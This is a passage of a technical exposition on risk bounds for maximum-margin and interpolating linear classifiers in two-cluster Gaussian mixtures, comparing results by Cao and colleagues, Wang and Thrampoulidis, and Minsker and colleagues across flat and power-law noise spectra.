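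The Frobenius norm enters the exponent because w contains the noise of the training examples, and a new example's noise overlaps with it. Adding many low-variance features can raise the trace much more than the Frobenius norm. With 100 examples and a flat spectrum in 10,000 dimensions, the trace and n·‖Σ‖_F are both 10,000, so the theorem applies only if C is at most 1. Adding 100 million features with no signal and a variance of 0.001 each raises the trace to 110,000 but increases ‖Σ‖_F² by only 1%. The theorem then applies for C up to almost 11, and the exponent barely changes.

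Cao and colleagues point out that many spectra combine a very large trace with bounded Frobenius and operator norms, so the conditions hold easily and the bound is small. Some power-law spectra do this. The dimension d enters the theorem only through these norms. For a fixed covariance matrix with a finite trace, however, the conditions limit the number of examples, since n^(3/2) cannot exceed tr(Σ)/(C‖Σ‖). The theorem therefore describes sequences of problems in which the trace grows with n, rather than a single problem with ever more data.

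### Is the operator-norm term real?

The term n‖Σ‖² has no counterpart in the idealised calculation. It is the largest of the three only if ‖Σ‖_F²/‖Σ‖² is below n and ‖μ‖_Σ is below ‖Σ‖. This happens when a few directions are much noisier than the rest and the signal lies mostly in other directions.

For example, take 100 examples in a million dimensions, with one eigenvalue of 300 and all others equal to 1. Let μ have length 20 and lie along a direction with variance 1. Then

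- n‖μ‖_Σ² is 40,000,
- ‖Σ‖_F² is 1.09 million,
- n‖Σ‖² is 9 million.

With all three terms, the ratio in the exponent is 1.6. Without n‖Σ‖² it is 14.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.01% for the averaging classifier. The maximum-margin classifier is almost identical to it here, so the theorem greatly overstates the maximum-margin classifier's risk.

The term comes from the inequality for QΣQᵀ, which holds for every vector a. In the worst case, a weights each training example in proportion to its noise along the top eigenvector, so the contributions all add up. But the actual a is close to the label vector y, whose signs are independent of the noise, so the contributions mostly cancel.

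One can use this to sharpen the theorem under its own conditions. They force (QQᵀ)⁻¹y to agree with y/tr(Σ) up to a vector of length of order 1/tr(Σ), compared with √n/tr(Σ) for the vector itself. For the main part, the quantity yᵀQΣQᵀy is a sum of independent terms with mean n‖Σ‖_F². Except with a probability of order 1/n, it stays below a multiple of

n·(‖Σ‖_F² + ln(n)·‖Σ‖²).

In the worst case, the small remainder adds a term of order ‖Σ‖_F² + n‖Σ‖², which is at most (n + 1)·‖Σ‖_F². The part of a that contains Qμ adds less than the bound on I₂ already allows. In the theorem's denominator, ln(n)·‖Σ‖² can therefore replace n‖Σ‖². At a fixed confidence such as 99%, instead of 1 − 1/n, the logarithm becomes a constant, and ‖Σ‖_F² absorbs the term because it is never smaller than ‖Σ‖².

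Under these conditions, the operator norm, like the trace, helps determine whether the noise vectors are close enough to perpendicular, and the Frobenius norm and ‖μ‖_Σ determine the risk.

### Lower bounds

A second theorem by Cao and colleagues gives lower bounds on the risk for Gaussian noise, under the same conditions and again with probability at least 1 − 1/n. It has two cases, whose constants C′ and C″ may differ from those in the upper bound.

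If n‖μ‖_Σ² ≥ C·(‖Σ‖_F² + n‖Σ‖²), then

risk ≥ C″·exp(−C′·‖μ‖⁴/‖μ‖_Σ²).

If ‖Σ‖_F² ≥ C·n·(‖μ‖_Σ² + ‖Σ‖²), then

risk ≥ C″·exp(−C′·n‖μ‖⁴/‖Σ‖_F²).

In each case a single term dominates the denominator of the upper bound, and the lower bound has the same exponent up to a constant. When ‖Σ‖_F² dominates, the risk of the maximum-margin classifier therefore tends to zero only if ‖μ‖ grows faster than the signal threshold (‖Σ‖_F²/n)^(1/4).

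Cao and colleagues call their bound tight on this basis. The match is looser than "tight" suggests, because a constant factor in the exponent can change the risk by orders of magnitude. For example, exponents of −3 and −12 differ by a factor of 4 but give bounds of 5% and 0.0006%.

The lower bounds do not cover the case where n‖Σ‖² is the largest term. At a fixed confidence level, no matching lower bound is possible there in general, because the true exponent can be much larger, as in the example with one eigenvalue of 300. The lower bounds also do not cover cases where ‖Σ‖_F² and n‖μ‖_Σ² are of similar size, but this gap comes from the method of proof. The proof bounds wᵀΣw from below with the triangle inequality, which gives only (√I₂ − √I₃)². If I₂ and I₃ are about equal, this bound can be zero even though wᵀΣw is not. In the idealised calculation, the cross term is small whenever ‖Σ‖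 is much smaller than ‖Σ‖_F, so the two parts of the noise add rather than cancel.

### Flat spectra

For Σ = I, the trace is d, the Frobenius norm is √d, the operator norm is 1 and ‖μ‖_Σ equals ‖μ‖. If

d ≥ C·max{n², n·√(ln n)·‖μ‖} and ‖μ‖ ≥ C,

the theorem becomes

risk ≤ exp(−C′·n‖μ‖⁴ / (n‖μ‖² + d)).

The operator-norm term is n in this case, and it drops out because d is larger.

When ‖μ‖² is above d/n, the exponent is of order ‖μ‖². The best possible classifier, with risk Φ(−‖μ‖), has an exponent of the same order, so fitting every label reduces the exponent by only a constant factor. When ‖μ‖² is below d/n, the exponent is of order n‖μ‖⁴/d, which tends to infinity only if ‖μ‖ grows faster than (d/n)^(1/4). This confirms the threshold that the two-level spectrum suggested by analogy.

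Chatterji and Long's earlier bound, exp(−c·‖μ‖⁴/d), lacks the factor n. In the table, d is a million and ‖μ‖ is 20. The last column gives the averaging classifier's risk, Φ(−√E), where E is the exponent in the 2021 bound with C′ = 1.

| Training examples n | ‖μ‖⁴/d (2020) | n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d) (2021) | Risk of the averaging classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 10% |
| 30 | 0.16 | 4.7 | 1.5% |
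| 100 | 0.16 | 15.4 | 0.004% |

The exponent from 2020 stays the same however much data the learner has, while the one from 2021 follows the fall in the risk.

The 2021 theorem by Cao and colleagues also allows stronger signals. Chatterji and Long's earlier theorem requires d to exceed a multiple of n‖μ‖². With constants set to 1, a million dimensions and 100 examples, that limits ‖μ‖ to 100. The 2021 theorem requires d to exceed only a multiple of n·√(ln n)·‖μ‖, which allows ‖μ‖ up to about 4,700 in the same setting. The earlier theorem therefore does not cover the range in which the exponent is of order ‖μ‖². Unlike the 2021 theorem, however, it covers training sets in which an adversary has flipped some of the labels.

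One application is the rare/weak feature model, in which only a few of many features carry any information. The noise covariance is the identity, and μ has s non-zero entries, each equal to γ. Then ‖μ‖² = γ²s, and the bound is

risk ≤ exp(−C′·nγ⁴s² / (nγ²s + d)).

When n and γ are fixed, the exponent tends to infinity exactly when s grows faster than √d. The paper has d² instead of √d here, which cannot be right because s is at most d. For general n, the number of useful features has to be well above √(d/n)/γ². With 100 examples, a million features and γ = 1, this threshold is 100 features.

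The table's last row corresponds to 400 such features. The risk there is 0.004%, even though 999,600 of the million features are pure noise. A learner who knew that the signal was sparse could do much better. After multiplication by the labels, each useful feature has an average about ten standard errors from zero, so keeping only features beyond seven standard errors would retain nearly all of the 400 and almost none of the noise features. The risk would then be close to the best achievable, Φ(−20), which is practically zero. The maximum-margin classifier has a higher risk because it keeps a small weight on every noise feature.

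### The parallel result of Wang and Thrampoulidis

Wang and Thrampoulidis also bound the risk of the interpolator for two clusters, with Gaussian noise. Their theorem for uneven spectra assumes that n·λ₁ is smaller than the sum of the other eigenvalues by some constant factor. The signal has to satisfy

‖μ‖² > C₁·n‖μ‖_Σ²/tr(Σ) + C₂·‖μ‖_Σ.

Subtracting the right-hand side from the left gives a reduced signal, m. When the trace also exceeds n‖μ‖_Σ, the bound is

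risk ≤ exp(−m² / (C₃·‖Σ‖_F² + C₄·‖μ‖_Σ²)).

The trace appears here only as a correction to the signal, and the correction vanishes as the trace grows. The exponent then has the order of ‖μ‖⁴/(‖Σ‖_F² + ‖μ‖_Σ²). The bound of Cao and colleagues divides ‖Σ‖_F² by n. For the last row of the table above, the general theorem of Wang and Thrampoulidis gives a ratio of 0.16, no better than the bound from 2020, even though 100 examples are enough for a ratio of 15.4. Their bound has no operator-norm term, but this does not make it sharper, because ‖Σ‖² is at most ‖Σ‖_F².

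For flat spectra, they have a separate theorem that does include the effect of n:

risk ≤ exp(−‖μ‖²·((1 − n/d)·‖μ‖ − C₁)² / (C₂·(d/n + ‖μ‖²))).

The theorem of Wang and Thrampoulidis holds for the interpolator when d exceeds a constant multiple of n and (1 − n/d)·‖μ‖ exceeds a constant. When d is much larger than n, its exponent has the same order as the one in the bound of Cao and colleagues. The factor 1 − n/d matters only when d is close to n, and Cao and colleagues exclude that range by requiring d ≥ C·n². The theorem of Wang and Thrampoulidis therefore covers more cases for flat Gaussian clusters, but the bound of Cao and colleagues is sharper for uneven spectra and also holds for sub-Gaussian noise.

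Wang and Thrampoulidis checked their formula in simulations with 100 examples, a flat spectrum and signal strengths ‖μ‖² of 3, 5, 8 and 10. As d increased, the error first fell and then rose. The formula explains both changes, because the factor 1 − n/d is small near d = n, and the term d/n grows while the signal stays fixed when d is much larger than n. They then divided the negative logarithm of the error by ‖μ‖² for small d and by ‖μ‖⁴ for large d. The resulting curves for the four signals were almost parallel, which supports the change from ‖μ‖² to ‖μ‖⁴ in the exponent.

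The two papers' comparisons with each other are confusing because Wang and Thrampoulidis revised theirs after Cao and colleagues posted. Wang and Thrampoulidis's first version, from 2020, covered only flat spectra. For signals with ‖μ‖² below d/n, it required ‖μ‖⁴ to grow faster than (d/n)^(3/2). Cao and colleagues then required only that ‖μ‖⁴ grow faster than d/n, which lowers the threshold for ‖μ‖ from about 32 to 10 when d/n = 10,000. They report in a footnote that Wang and Thrampoulidis posted an update a week after their own paper, with sharper bounds and results for uneven spectra. Their main text criticises earlier work on two clusters for neglecting the spectrum, and this criticism therefore applies to the first version. The later version's flat-spectrum bound has the same threshold as the bound from Cao and colleagues.

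### The direction of the signal

None of the three norms depends on where μ points. The direction enters only through ‖μ‖_Σ. Suppose μ lies along the eigenvector v_k, so that ‖μ‖_Σ² = λ_k‖μ‖². Cao and colleagues state the bound for this case as

risk ≤ exp(−C′·n‖μ‖⁴ / (n·λ_k·‖μ‖² + ‖Σ‖_F² + n‖Σ‖²)).

The conditions also become easier to meet when λ_k is small, meaning that the signal lies along a low-variance direction. The trace must exceed a multiple of n·√(λ_k·ln n)·‖μ‖ and satisfy the two conditions that do not involve μ, and ‖μ‖² must exceed a multiple of λ_k. If μ mixes several eigenvectors, an average of their eigenvalues replaces λ_k, with each eigenvalue weighted by the share of ‖μ‖² along its eigenvector.

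But the benefit is limited because λ_k affects only one term of the denominator. The next table uses 100 examples in about a million dimensions. One direction has variance 100, one has variance 0.01, and the rest have variance 1. The signal strength is 20 throughout, and ‖Σ‖_F² is 1.01 million.

| Noise variance along μ | n‖μ‖_Σ² | Risk of the averaging classifier | Best achievable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
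| 100 | 4,000,000 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 40,000 | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.003% | practically 0 |

The trace is large enough here that the maximum-margin classifier is nearly the same as the averaging classifier. Moving the signal out of the noisiest direction reduces the risk by a factor of several hundred. A further hundredfold drop in the noise along μ has almost no effect on the risk, because most of the remaining noise in the output comes from the error in estimating μ, which is spread over all the other directions.

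The best classifier adjusts for Σ, so its signal-to-noise ratio is ‖μ‖/√λ_k, which rises from 2 to 20 and then to 200 down the table. The maximum-margin classifier does not adjust for the covariance in this way when the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. In this example, it comes close to the best achievable risk only when the signal lies along the noisiest direction, where the problem is hard for every classifier.

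Wang and Thrampoulidis tested how the signal's direction affects the error, using 100 examples and a growing number of features d. They kept ‖Σ‖_F² equal to d and ‖μ‖² equal to d/64, and made one eigenvalue larger and one smaller than the rest. At d = 1,000, the largest eigenvalue was 3.5, the smallest was 0.35, and all others were 0.99. They placed the signal entirely along the noisiest direction, entirely along the quietest, or equally along all directions. The error was highest when the signal lay along the noisiest direction and lowest when it lay along the quietest, as both risk bounds predict.

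## Polynomially decaying eigenvalues and the signal a classifier needs

The 2021 risk bound of Cao and colleagues works best when the trace is large and the Frobenius norm is small. A power-law spectrum, λ_k = k^(−α) for k = 1 to d, can have both properties, unlike a flat spectrum of ones, whose trace equals its squared Frobenius norm. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and α sets how fast the others fall. For example, the hundredth eigenvalue is 0.1 if α = 1/2 and 0.01 if α = 1.

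Power laws are a common assumption about spectra. *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022), for instance, assumes a power-law spectrum in a different data model, where the components of the signal also follow a power law.

### One integral for both norms

The trace is the sum of k^(−α) and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of k^(−2α). Both have the form 1 + 2^(−s) + … + d^(−s), with s = α for the trace and s = 2α for the squared Frobenius norm. Since the terms decrease, an integral fixes the sum to within 1:

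(d^(1−s) − 1)/(1 − s) ≤ 1 + 2^(−s) + … + d^(−s) ≤ 1 + (d^(1−s) − 1)/(1 − s).

At s = 1 the fraction becomes ln d. For s below 1 the sum grows like a power of d, and for s above 1 it never exceeds s/(s − 1). The squared Frobenius norm therefore stays bounded as d grows when α > 1/2, but the trace stays bounded only when α > 1.

| Exponent | tr(Σ) | ‖Σ‖_F² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ α < 1/2 | about d^(1−α)/(1−α) | about d^(1−2α)/(1−2α) |
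| α = 1/2 | about 2√d | about ln d |
| 1/2 < α < 1 | about d^(1−α)/(1−α) | at most 2α/(2α−1) |
| α = 1 | about ln d | below 1.65 |
| α > 1 | at most α/(α−1) | at most 2α/(2α−1) |

Between 1/2 and 1, extra dimensions make the noise vectors longer without adding much to their overlaps.

### The signal threshold

With ‖Σ‖ = 1, the exponent in the risk bound is a constant times

n‖μ‖⁴ / (n‖μ‖_Σ² + ‖Σ‖_F² + n).

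The risk tends to zero if the numerator grows faster than each of the three terms in the denominator. No eigenvalue exceeds 1, so ‖μ‖_Σ is at most ‖μ‖, and the numerator divided by n‖μ‖_Σ² is at least ‖μ‖². The numerator divided by n is ‖μ‖⁴. Both ratios tend to infinity as long as ‖μ‖ grows without limit, however slowly. The signal threshold is therefore at least of order 1. The Frobenius term also requires ‖μ‖ to grow faster than (‖Σ‖_F²/n)^(1/4). Inserting the sums gives the following thresholds.

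| Exponent | ‖μ‖ must grow faster than |
|---|---|
| 0 ≤ α < 1/2 | the larger of 1 and d^(1/4−α/2)·n^(−1/4) |
| α = 1/2 | the larger of 1 and (ln d / n)^(1/4) |
| 1/2 < α < 1 | 1 |

Cao and colleagues prove this version in an appendix. Their main text treats n as a constant and drops it from the formulas.

The discussion after the corollary contains two misprints. For α below 1/2, it gives the threshold as d^(1/4), which holds only for a flat spectrum. The correct threshold is d^(1/4−α/2). With α = 1/4 and a million dimensions, this is 5.6, while d^(1/4) is 32. For α between 1/2 and 1, the discussion gives the signal needed for a risk of at most ε as a multiple of √(log ε), but log ε is negative. The correct expression is √(log(1/ε)), because the exponent is of order ‖μ‖² in this range. Reducing the guaranteed risk from 1% to 0.01% therefore requires a signal only about 1.4 times as strong.

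For the maximum-margin classifier, the growth with d below α = 1/2 is real, not just a weakness of the upper bound. When ‖Σ‖_F² is much larger than n, Cao and colleagues' lower bound applies near the threshold, and its exponent has the same order as the upper bound's. The floor is also real if μ lies along the noisiest direction, since even the best classifier then has risk Φ(−‖μ‖).

The floor sets the threshold more often than is apparent from the formulas. At α = 1/2, the logarithmic term exceeds the floor only if ln d exceeds n, which requires about 485 million dimensions for 20 examples and more than 10⁴³ for 100. For α below 1/2, d has to exceed roughly n^(1/(1−2α)), which is n² at α = 1/4 and n¹⁰ at α = 0.45.

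### Twenty examples in a million dimensions

The next table gives results for four spectra with n = 20, d = 1,000,000 and the unknown constant C in the theorem's conditions set to 1. The last row uses the formula for idealised noise to give the averaging classifier's risk when a signal with ‖μ‖ = 3 lies along the noisiest direction.

| | α = 0 | α = 1/4 | α = 1/2 | α = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
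| tr(Σ) | 1,000,000 | 42,000 | 2,000 | 123 |
| ‖Σ‖_F² | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 14.4 | 2.6 |
| (‖Σ‖_F²/n)^(1/4) | 15 | 3.2 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| n^(3/2)·‖Σ‖ | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| n·‖Σ‖_F | 20,000 | 894 | 76 | 32 |
| Largest ‖μ‖_Σ allowed | 28,900 | 1,220 | 58 | 3.6 |
| Risk at ‖μ‖ = 3 | 48% | 19% | 0.19% | 0.15% |

A signal of length 3 is almost useless with the flat spectrum, but at α = 3/4 the same signal brings the risk close to the best achievable value of 0.13%. The difference comes entirely from the Frobenius norm, because the largest eigenvalue and the noise along μ are the same in every column.

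All four spectra satisfy the trace conditions, but the margin shrinks as α grows. The trace exceeds the larger of the two noise requirements by a factor of about 50 at α = 0, 47 at α = 1/4 and 22 at α = 1/2, but only 1.4 at α = 3/4. If C were 10, the first three spectra would still qualify and the fourth would need about 2.5 billion dimensions. The limit on ‖μ‖_Σ also becomes tight at α = 3/4. A signal along the noisiest direction has ‖μ‖_Σ = ‖μ‖, so the theorem covers only lengths between about 1 and 3.6. A signal spread evenly over all directions could be as long as 320. As before, this upper limit is needed only to keep the two classifiers equal.

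The spectrum that needs the weakest signal is thus also the one for which the theorem is hardest to apply.

### What changes at α = 1/2

Cao and colleagues describe the change at α = 1/2 as a "phase transition" in the condition on ‖μ‖, which refers to how the threshold grows as d tends to infinity with n fixed. The threshold grows like d^(1/4 − α/2) when α is below 1/2 and does not grow with d when α is above 1/2. If the threshold is already above the floor, multiplying d by ten raises it by 78% at α = 0, 33% at α = 1/4 and 12% at α = 0.4. The exponent falls steadily to zero at α = 1/2 and stays there, so even in the limit it changes slope but does not jump.

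At any finite d, the risk changes gradually with α, because the squared Frobenius norm is a finite sum of terms k^(−2α) that are each smooth in α. The sum is close to (d^(1−2α) − 1)/(1 − 2α), which passes through ln d at α = 1/2, and it differs much from ln d only if |1 − 2α|·ln d is at least about 1. In a million dimensions, this means α must be at least about 0.036 away from 1/2, and halving that distance requires squaring the dimension.

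The next table again uses 20 examples and a signal of length 3 along the noisiest direction. Each cell gives ‖Σ‖_F², followed by the averaging classifier's risk.

| Dimension d | α = 0.45 | α = 0.50 | α = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 30; 0.28% | 14; 0.19% | 8; 0.17% |
| 10¹² | 149; 1.3% | 28; 0.26% | 10; 0.18% |
| 10²⁴ | 2,500; 22% | 56; 0.44% | 10.5; 0.18% |

With a million features, the measured risk hardly differs between exponents on either side of 1/2. The difference becomes clear only at dimensions that no data set has. In practice, it is therefore better to compute ‖Σ‖_F²/n directly than to estimate the exponent and check whether it is above or below 1/2.

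The value α = 1/2 comes from the squared eigenvalues in the Frobenius norm, which is also why the formula for the variance in regression changes there. A bound that uses other norms changes at a different α. For heavy-tailed noise, the bound of Hashimoto and colleagues has tr(Σ)·‖Σ‖ in place of ‖Σ‖_F², so the signal it requires still grows with d when α is between 1/2 and 1.

Cao and colleagues conclude that their result covers infinite-dimensional data when α is between 1/2 and 1, but this is true only in the limit as d grows. The eigenvalues have an infinite sum in that range, so an infinite-dimensional noise vector would have infinite length. The risk still has a sensible limit because the noise in the classifier's output depends on the squared eigenvalues, whose sum is finite.

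### Signals away from the noisiest direction

The floor of order 1 assumes the worst direction for μ. With α = 3/4, 20 examples, a million dimensions and ‖μ‖ = 1, the averaging classifier has an error rate of about 17% if μ lies along the top eigenvector, and no classifier can do better than 16%. If μ is instead spread evenly over all directions, ‖μ‖_Σ² drops from 1 to about 0.0001 and the averaging classifier's error rate falls to about 0.3%.

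For the evenly spread signal, only the operator-norm term in the 2021 bound sets a floor. As the previous section showed, that term can be dropped at a fixed confidence level under the theorem's conditions. The threshold is then (‖Σ‖_F²/n)^(1/4) for every α below 1, as long as d is large enough that ‖μ‖_Σ doesn't matter. For α between 1/2 and 1, the threshold falls like n^(−1/4), so the signal can be much shorter than 1.

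### How many dimensions the conditions require

The trace conditions set lower bounds on d. The trace is of order d^(1−α), so it exceeds a multiple of n^(3/2)·‖Σ‖ only if d is at least of order n^(3/(2(1−α))). The condition tr(Σ) ≥ C·n·‖Σ‖_F requires d to be at least of order n² for every α below 1/2, because d^(−α) appears on both sides and cancels. This Frobenius condition is the stricter of the two up to α = 1/4. Beyond that, the operator-norm condition is stricter, and the required dimension rises steeply with α.

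The weaker noise requirements of Minsker and colleagues, √(n ln n)·‖Σ‖_F and n·‖Σ‖, lower these dimensions. For any fixed α between 0 and 1, the operator-norm condition, n·‖Σ‖, is the stricter one once n is large, and it gives d of order n^(1/(1−α)). The table shows both versions, with values for n = 100 and all constants set to 1.

| Exponent | 2021: order of d | 2025: order of d | 2021, n = 100 | 2025, n = 100 |
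|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | n² | n ln n | 10,000 | 460 |
| α = 1/4 | n² | n^(4/3) | 11,000 | 500 |
| α = 1/2 | n³ | n² | 250,000 | 2,600 |
| α = 3/4 | n⁶ | n⁴ | 4 billion | 450,000 |
| α = 0.9 | n¹⁵ | n¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 25 billion |

The improvement is largest where the old condition was most restrictive. At α = 3/4, the old condition required far more features than ordinary data sets have, while the new one requires a number that some of them have.

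If the signal lies along the noisiest direction, ‖μ‖_Σ is at least of order 1. The signal condition in both versions, tr(Σ) ≥ C·n·√(ln n)·‖μ‖_Σ, then already requires d to be of order n^(1/(1−α)), up to logarithmic factors, so the 2025 noise requirements are no longer the main obstacle for such signals.

For other signals, the dimension can be lower still. In the general form of the 2025 theorem, the cut-off index k* of a power law is of order (n/d^(1−α))^(1/α) when d^(1−α) is below n. The factor √(1 + k*) then makes the signal condition binding. For a signal of length about 1 spread evenly over all directions, ‖μ‖_Σ is of order d^(−α/2). Solving for d and ignoring logarithms gives n^1.6 instead of n² at α = 1/2, and about n^2.1 instead of n⁴ at α = 3/4.

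All of these numbers depend on constants whose values neither paper gives, although Wang and Thrampoulidis do give a constant of 72 for their own slightly stricter noise condition. With only 20 examples, that condition requires about 6 million dimensions at α = 0, 230 million at α = 1/2 and 10¹⁵ at α = 3/4. Researchers rarely try to keep the constants small in proofs of this kind, so the classifiers probably coincide in far fewer dimensions.

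### Simulations

Cao and colleagues tested their bound on power-law spectra with Gaussian noise in 2,000 dimensions. They used five exponents α from 0 to 0.8 and either 10 or 100 training examples, drew μ in a random direction, and averaged the risk over 100 repetitions. The risk fell as ‖μ‖ grew and as α grew.

A further experiment used 10 examples and varied d. The risk was clearly higher in larger dimensions at α = 0.2, but the curves for different d almost coincided at α = 0.8. This is the clearest evidence for the predicted difference between exponents well below and well above 1/2. The experiment did not include exponents close to 1/2, where the calculation above predicts a gradual change.

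Another of their tests is harder to interpret, because they present the results as confirmation but report the opposite of the pattern they expected. When the Frobenius term dominates the denominator, −log(risk) should grow like ‖μ‖⁴, and when n‖μ‖_Σ² dominates, it should grow like ‖μ‖². Cao and colleagues expected the fourth power for 10 examples and small α, and the square for α above 1/2, where they argue that the Frobenius term cannot dominate. The growth they report was linear in ‖μ‖² for α = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and faster for α = 0.6 and 0.8.

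The results for large α fit the bound, but not for the paper's reason. Because μ had a random direction, ‖μ‖_Σ² was about ‖μ‖²·tr(Σ)/d, which is only 0.009·‖μ‖² at α = 0.8. The Frobenius term of 2.3 is therefore larger until ‖μ‖ reaches about 5, and the bound predicts fourth-power growth up to that point. For α = 0, it predicts fourth-power growth until ‖μ‖ reaches about 14. The linear growth observed at α = 0 may come from weak signals, for which the exponential bound describes the risk poorly. The risk is then near 50% and close to Φ(−x), with x proportional to ‖μ‖². While x is small, −log Φ(−x) grows roughly in proportion to x rather than x².

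Some of the simulations also fall outside the theorem's conditions. Cao and colleagues computed the minimum-norm interpolator, reasoning that it equals the maximum-margin classifier in this setting. If the constants are set to 1, the noise conditions hold with 10 examples for every exponent except 0.8, but fail with 100 examples for all five exponents. With 100 examples and α = 0.8, the trace is 18, while the theorem requires at least 1,000. The results for 100 examples are therefore evidence about the interpolator, and apply to the maximum-margin classifier only if the two are still close.

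### The boundary at α = 1

The corollary of Cao and colleagues does not cover α = 1 because the trace then grows too slowly, as about ln d. The condition tr(Σ) ≥ C·n^(3/2) would therefore require d to be exponentially large in n^(3/2). For 20 examples and C = 1, that is about 4 × 10³⁸ dimensions. The weaker operator-norm condition from 2025 reduces this to about 270 million, but the required dimension still grows exponentially with n.

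Above α = 1 no number of dimensions is enough, because the trace stays below α/(α − 1). At α = 3/2 the trace never exceeds 2.61, and the 2021 condition fails for any training set with more than one example. *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) reports even steeper spectra in real data, with fitted exponents of 1.82 and 1.84 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs.

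Switching from the maximum-margin classifier to the minimum-norm interpolator removes the exponential requirement at α = 1 but does not move the boundary by much. Tsigler and colleagues set aside the k largest eigenvalues, where k is at most a small fraction of n, and require the sum of the rest to exceed a large constant times

nλ_{k+1} + √(n·(λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)).

For any fixed α ≤ 1, this holds once d is a large enough multiple of n. When α is more than slightly above 1, it fails however large d is because, as in regression, the remaining eigenvalues sum to too little compared with nλ_{k+1}.

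The classifier may still generalise when these conditions fail, although the proofs no longer apply. If the labels are correct and the signal is strong, a theorem of Hashimoto and colleagues requires no condition on the trace. It requires only that ‖μ‖ exceed the length M of the longest noise vector in the training set by a constant factor greater than 2.

A short geometric argument shows why this is enough. The unit vector along μ gives every training example a margin of at least ‖μ‖ − M. Let w be the maximum-margin direction, scaled to length 1. Its smallest margin is at least as large, so

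wᵀμ + yᵢ·wᵀqᵢ ≥ ‖μ‖ − M for every i.

The noise contributes at most M to the left-hand side, which leaves wᵀμ ≥ ‖μ‖ − 2M. A new example adds noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 to the output, because the largest eigenvalue is 1. For Gaussian noise, the risk is therefore at most Φ(−(‖μ‖ − 2M)). If M = 3 and ‖μ‖ = 9, the risk is below 0.14%.

For α below 1, this argument requires a very strong signal, because M grows with d like the square root of the trace. For α above 1, the trace is bounded and M is at most of order √(ln n) for any d, so the signal threshold of the maximum-margin classifier is too. The risk bound of Minsker and colleagues for the averaging classifier has no trace condition, so a threshold of order 1 is enough for every α above 1/2.

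## Whether any classifier can do better: minimax results published in 2025

For power-law spectra with α below 1/2, the maximum-margin classifier needs a stronger signal as the dimension grows. One possible cause is that fitting every label wastes some of the signal, in which case a more careful method would need less. The other is that n examples contain too little information about μ, in which case no method can avoid the threshold.

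Minsker and colleagues showed that, for the least favourable direction of μ, the threshold comes from the task rather than the choice of classifier. Their paper appeared in a journal in July 2025, but Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2021) had posted the main bounds in November 2021 in *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model*, seven months after Cao and colleagues posted theirs.

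### The best worst case

For any single μ, no classifier can beat one that ignores the training data and always uses w = Σ⁻¹μ. That classifier is useless for most other values of μ, so a fair comparison has to cover a whole class of problems. A classifier's worst-case risk is its highest expected risk over the class, where the expectation averages over training sets. The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case risk that any classifier can achieve.

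The class must exclude very weak signals, or the answer would always be 50%. Minsker and colleagues measure the signal by its Euclidean length relative to the largest noise variance and require

‖μ‖² ≥ Δ²·‖Σ‖.

Write ρ = ‖Σ‖_F²/‖Σ‖² for the smallest of the three effective ranks. The class contains all Gaussian two-cluster problems with a given ρ and a signal of at least this strength. For every classifier, of any form, the worst expected risk over the class is at least

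C·exp(−c·Δ⁴ / (Δ² + ρ/n)),

where C and c are constants. The averaging classifier achieves a bound of the same form with different constants, even if the noise is only sub-Gaussian. The worst-case risk can therefore tend to zero if and only if ‖μ‖² grows faster than

‖Σ‖ + ‖Σ‖_F/√n.

The trace does not appear, even as a condition, because it matters only for classifiers that fit every label.

### Why no classifier can beat the threshold

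The flat case, Σ = I, has a short proof. Suppose μ has a known length but is equally likely to point in any direction. Let S be the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. For a new example x, the likelihood of the label y, averaged over all directions of μ, increases with ‖S + yx‖. The averaging classifier therefore makes the best guess, since it predicts +1 exactly when Sᵀx is positive, which is when ‖S + x‖ exceeds ‖S − x‖.

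Since the noise is the same in all directions, the averaging classifier has the same risk for every direction of μ. Any other classifier has at least that risk on average over directions, and therefore in its worst case. In the earlier example with a million dimensions, 100 examples and ‖μ‖² = 300, averaging has a risk of 0.15%. No method that has to learn μ from the examples can guarantee a lower risk, although someone who knew μ would almost never make an error.

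*Sharp optimal recovery in the two component Gaussian Mixture Model* (Ndaoud, 2018) used a similar argument with a Gaussian prior on μ and found the exact constant in the exponent, Δ⁴/(2(Δ² + d/n)). Simulations and exact formulas support the same conclusion. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites earlier work which found that, for two balanced Gaussian clouds, the best ridge penalty was infinite at every ratio of examples to dimensions. An infinite penalty reduces ridge to averaging.

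When the spectrum is uneven, a uniformly random direction is easier than the worst case, because part of the signal falls where there is little noise. Minsker and colleagues combine two harder cases.

In the first case, μ lies along the noisiest direction, so even a classifier that knows μ and Σ has risk Φ(−Δ). This risk accounts for the Δ² in the denominator.

In the second, μ is random, with independent normal components along the eigenvectors of Σ. The component along v_j has variance

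2Δ²·‖Σ‖·λ_j²/‖Σ‖_F².

These variances add up to 2Δ²·‖Σ‖, twice the required squared length, so μ is almost always long enough when ρ is large. The factor λ_j² puts most of the signal where the noise is strongest and makes the best classifier easy to find. That classifier starts from the average of the labelled examples and multiplies each component by a factor roughly proportional to λ_j, which shrinks the estimates of components that are probably small. It then divides each component by λ_j to allow for the noise in the new example. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving the averaging classifier with weights that differ by at most a constant factor.

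This rule's output has a signal of order Δ²·‖Σ‖ and a noise variance of at least order ‖Σ‖_F²/n. Dividing the square of the first by the second gives nΔ⁴/ρ, which accounts for the term ρ/n.

Because the proof fixes Σ and varies only μ, the bound applies to each covariance matrix separately. It also applies to classifiers that know Σ exactly.

### Why averaging reaches it

The weight vector of the averaging classifier is μ + ξ, where ξ is the average of the training noise after multiplication by the labels. The signal in the output is ‖μ‖² plus a small error, and the noise variance is at most

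2·‖μ‖_Σ² + 2·ξᵀΣξ.

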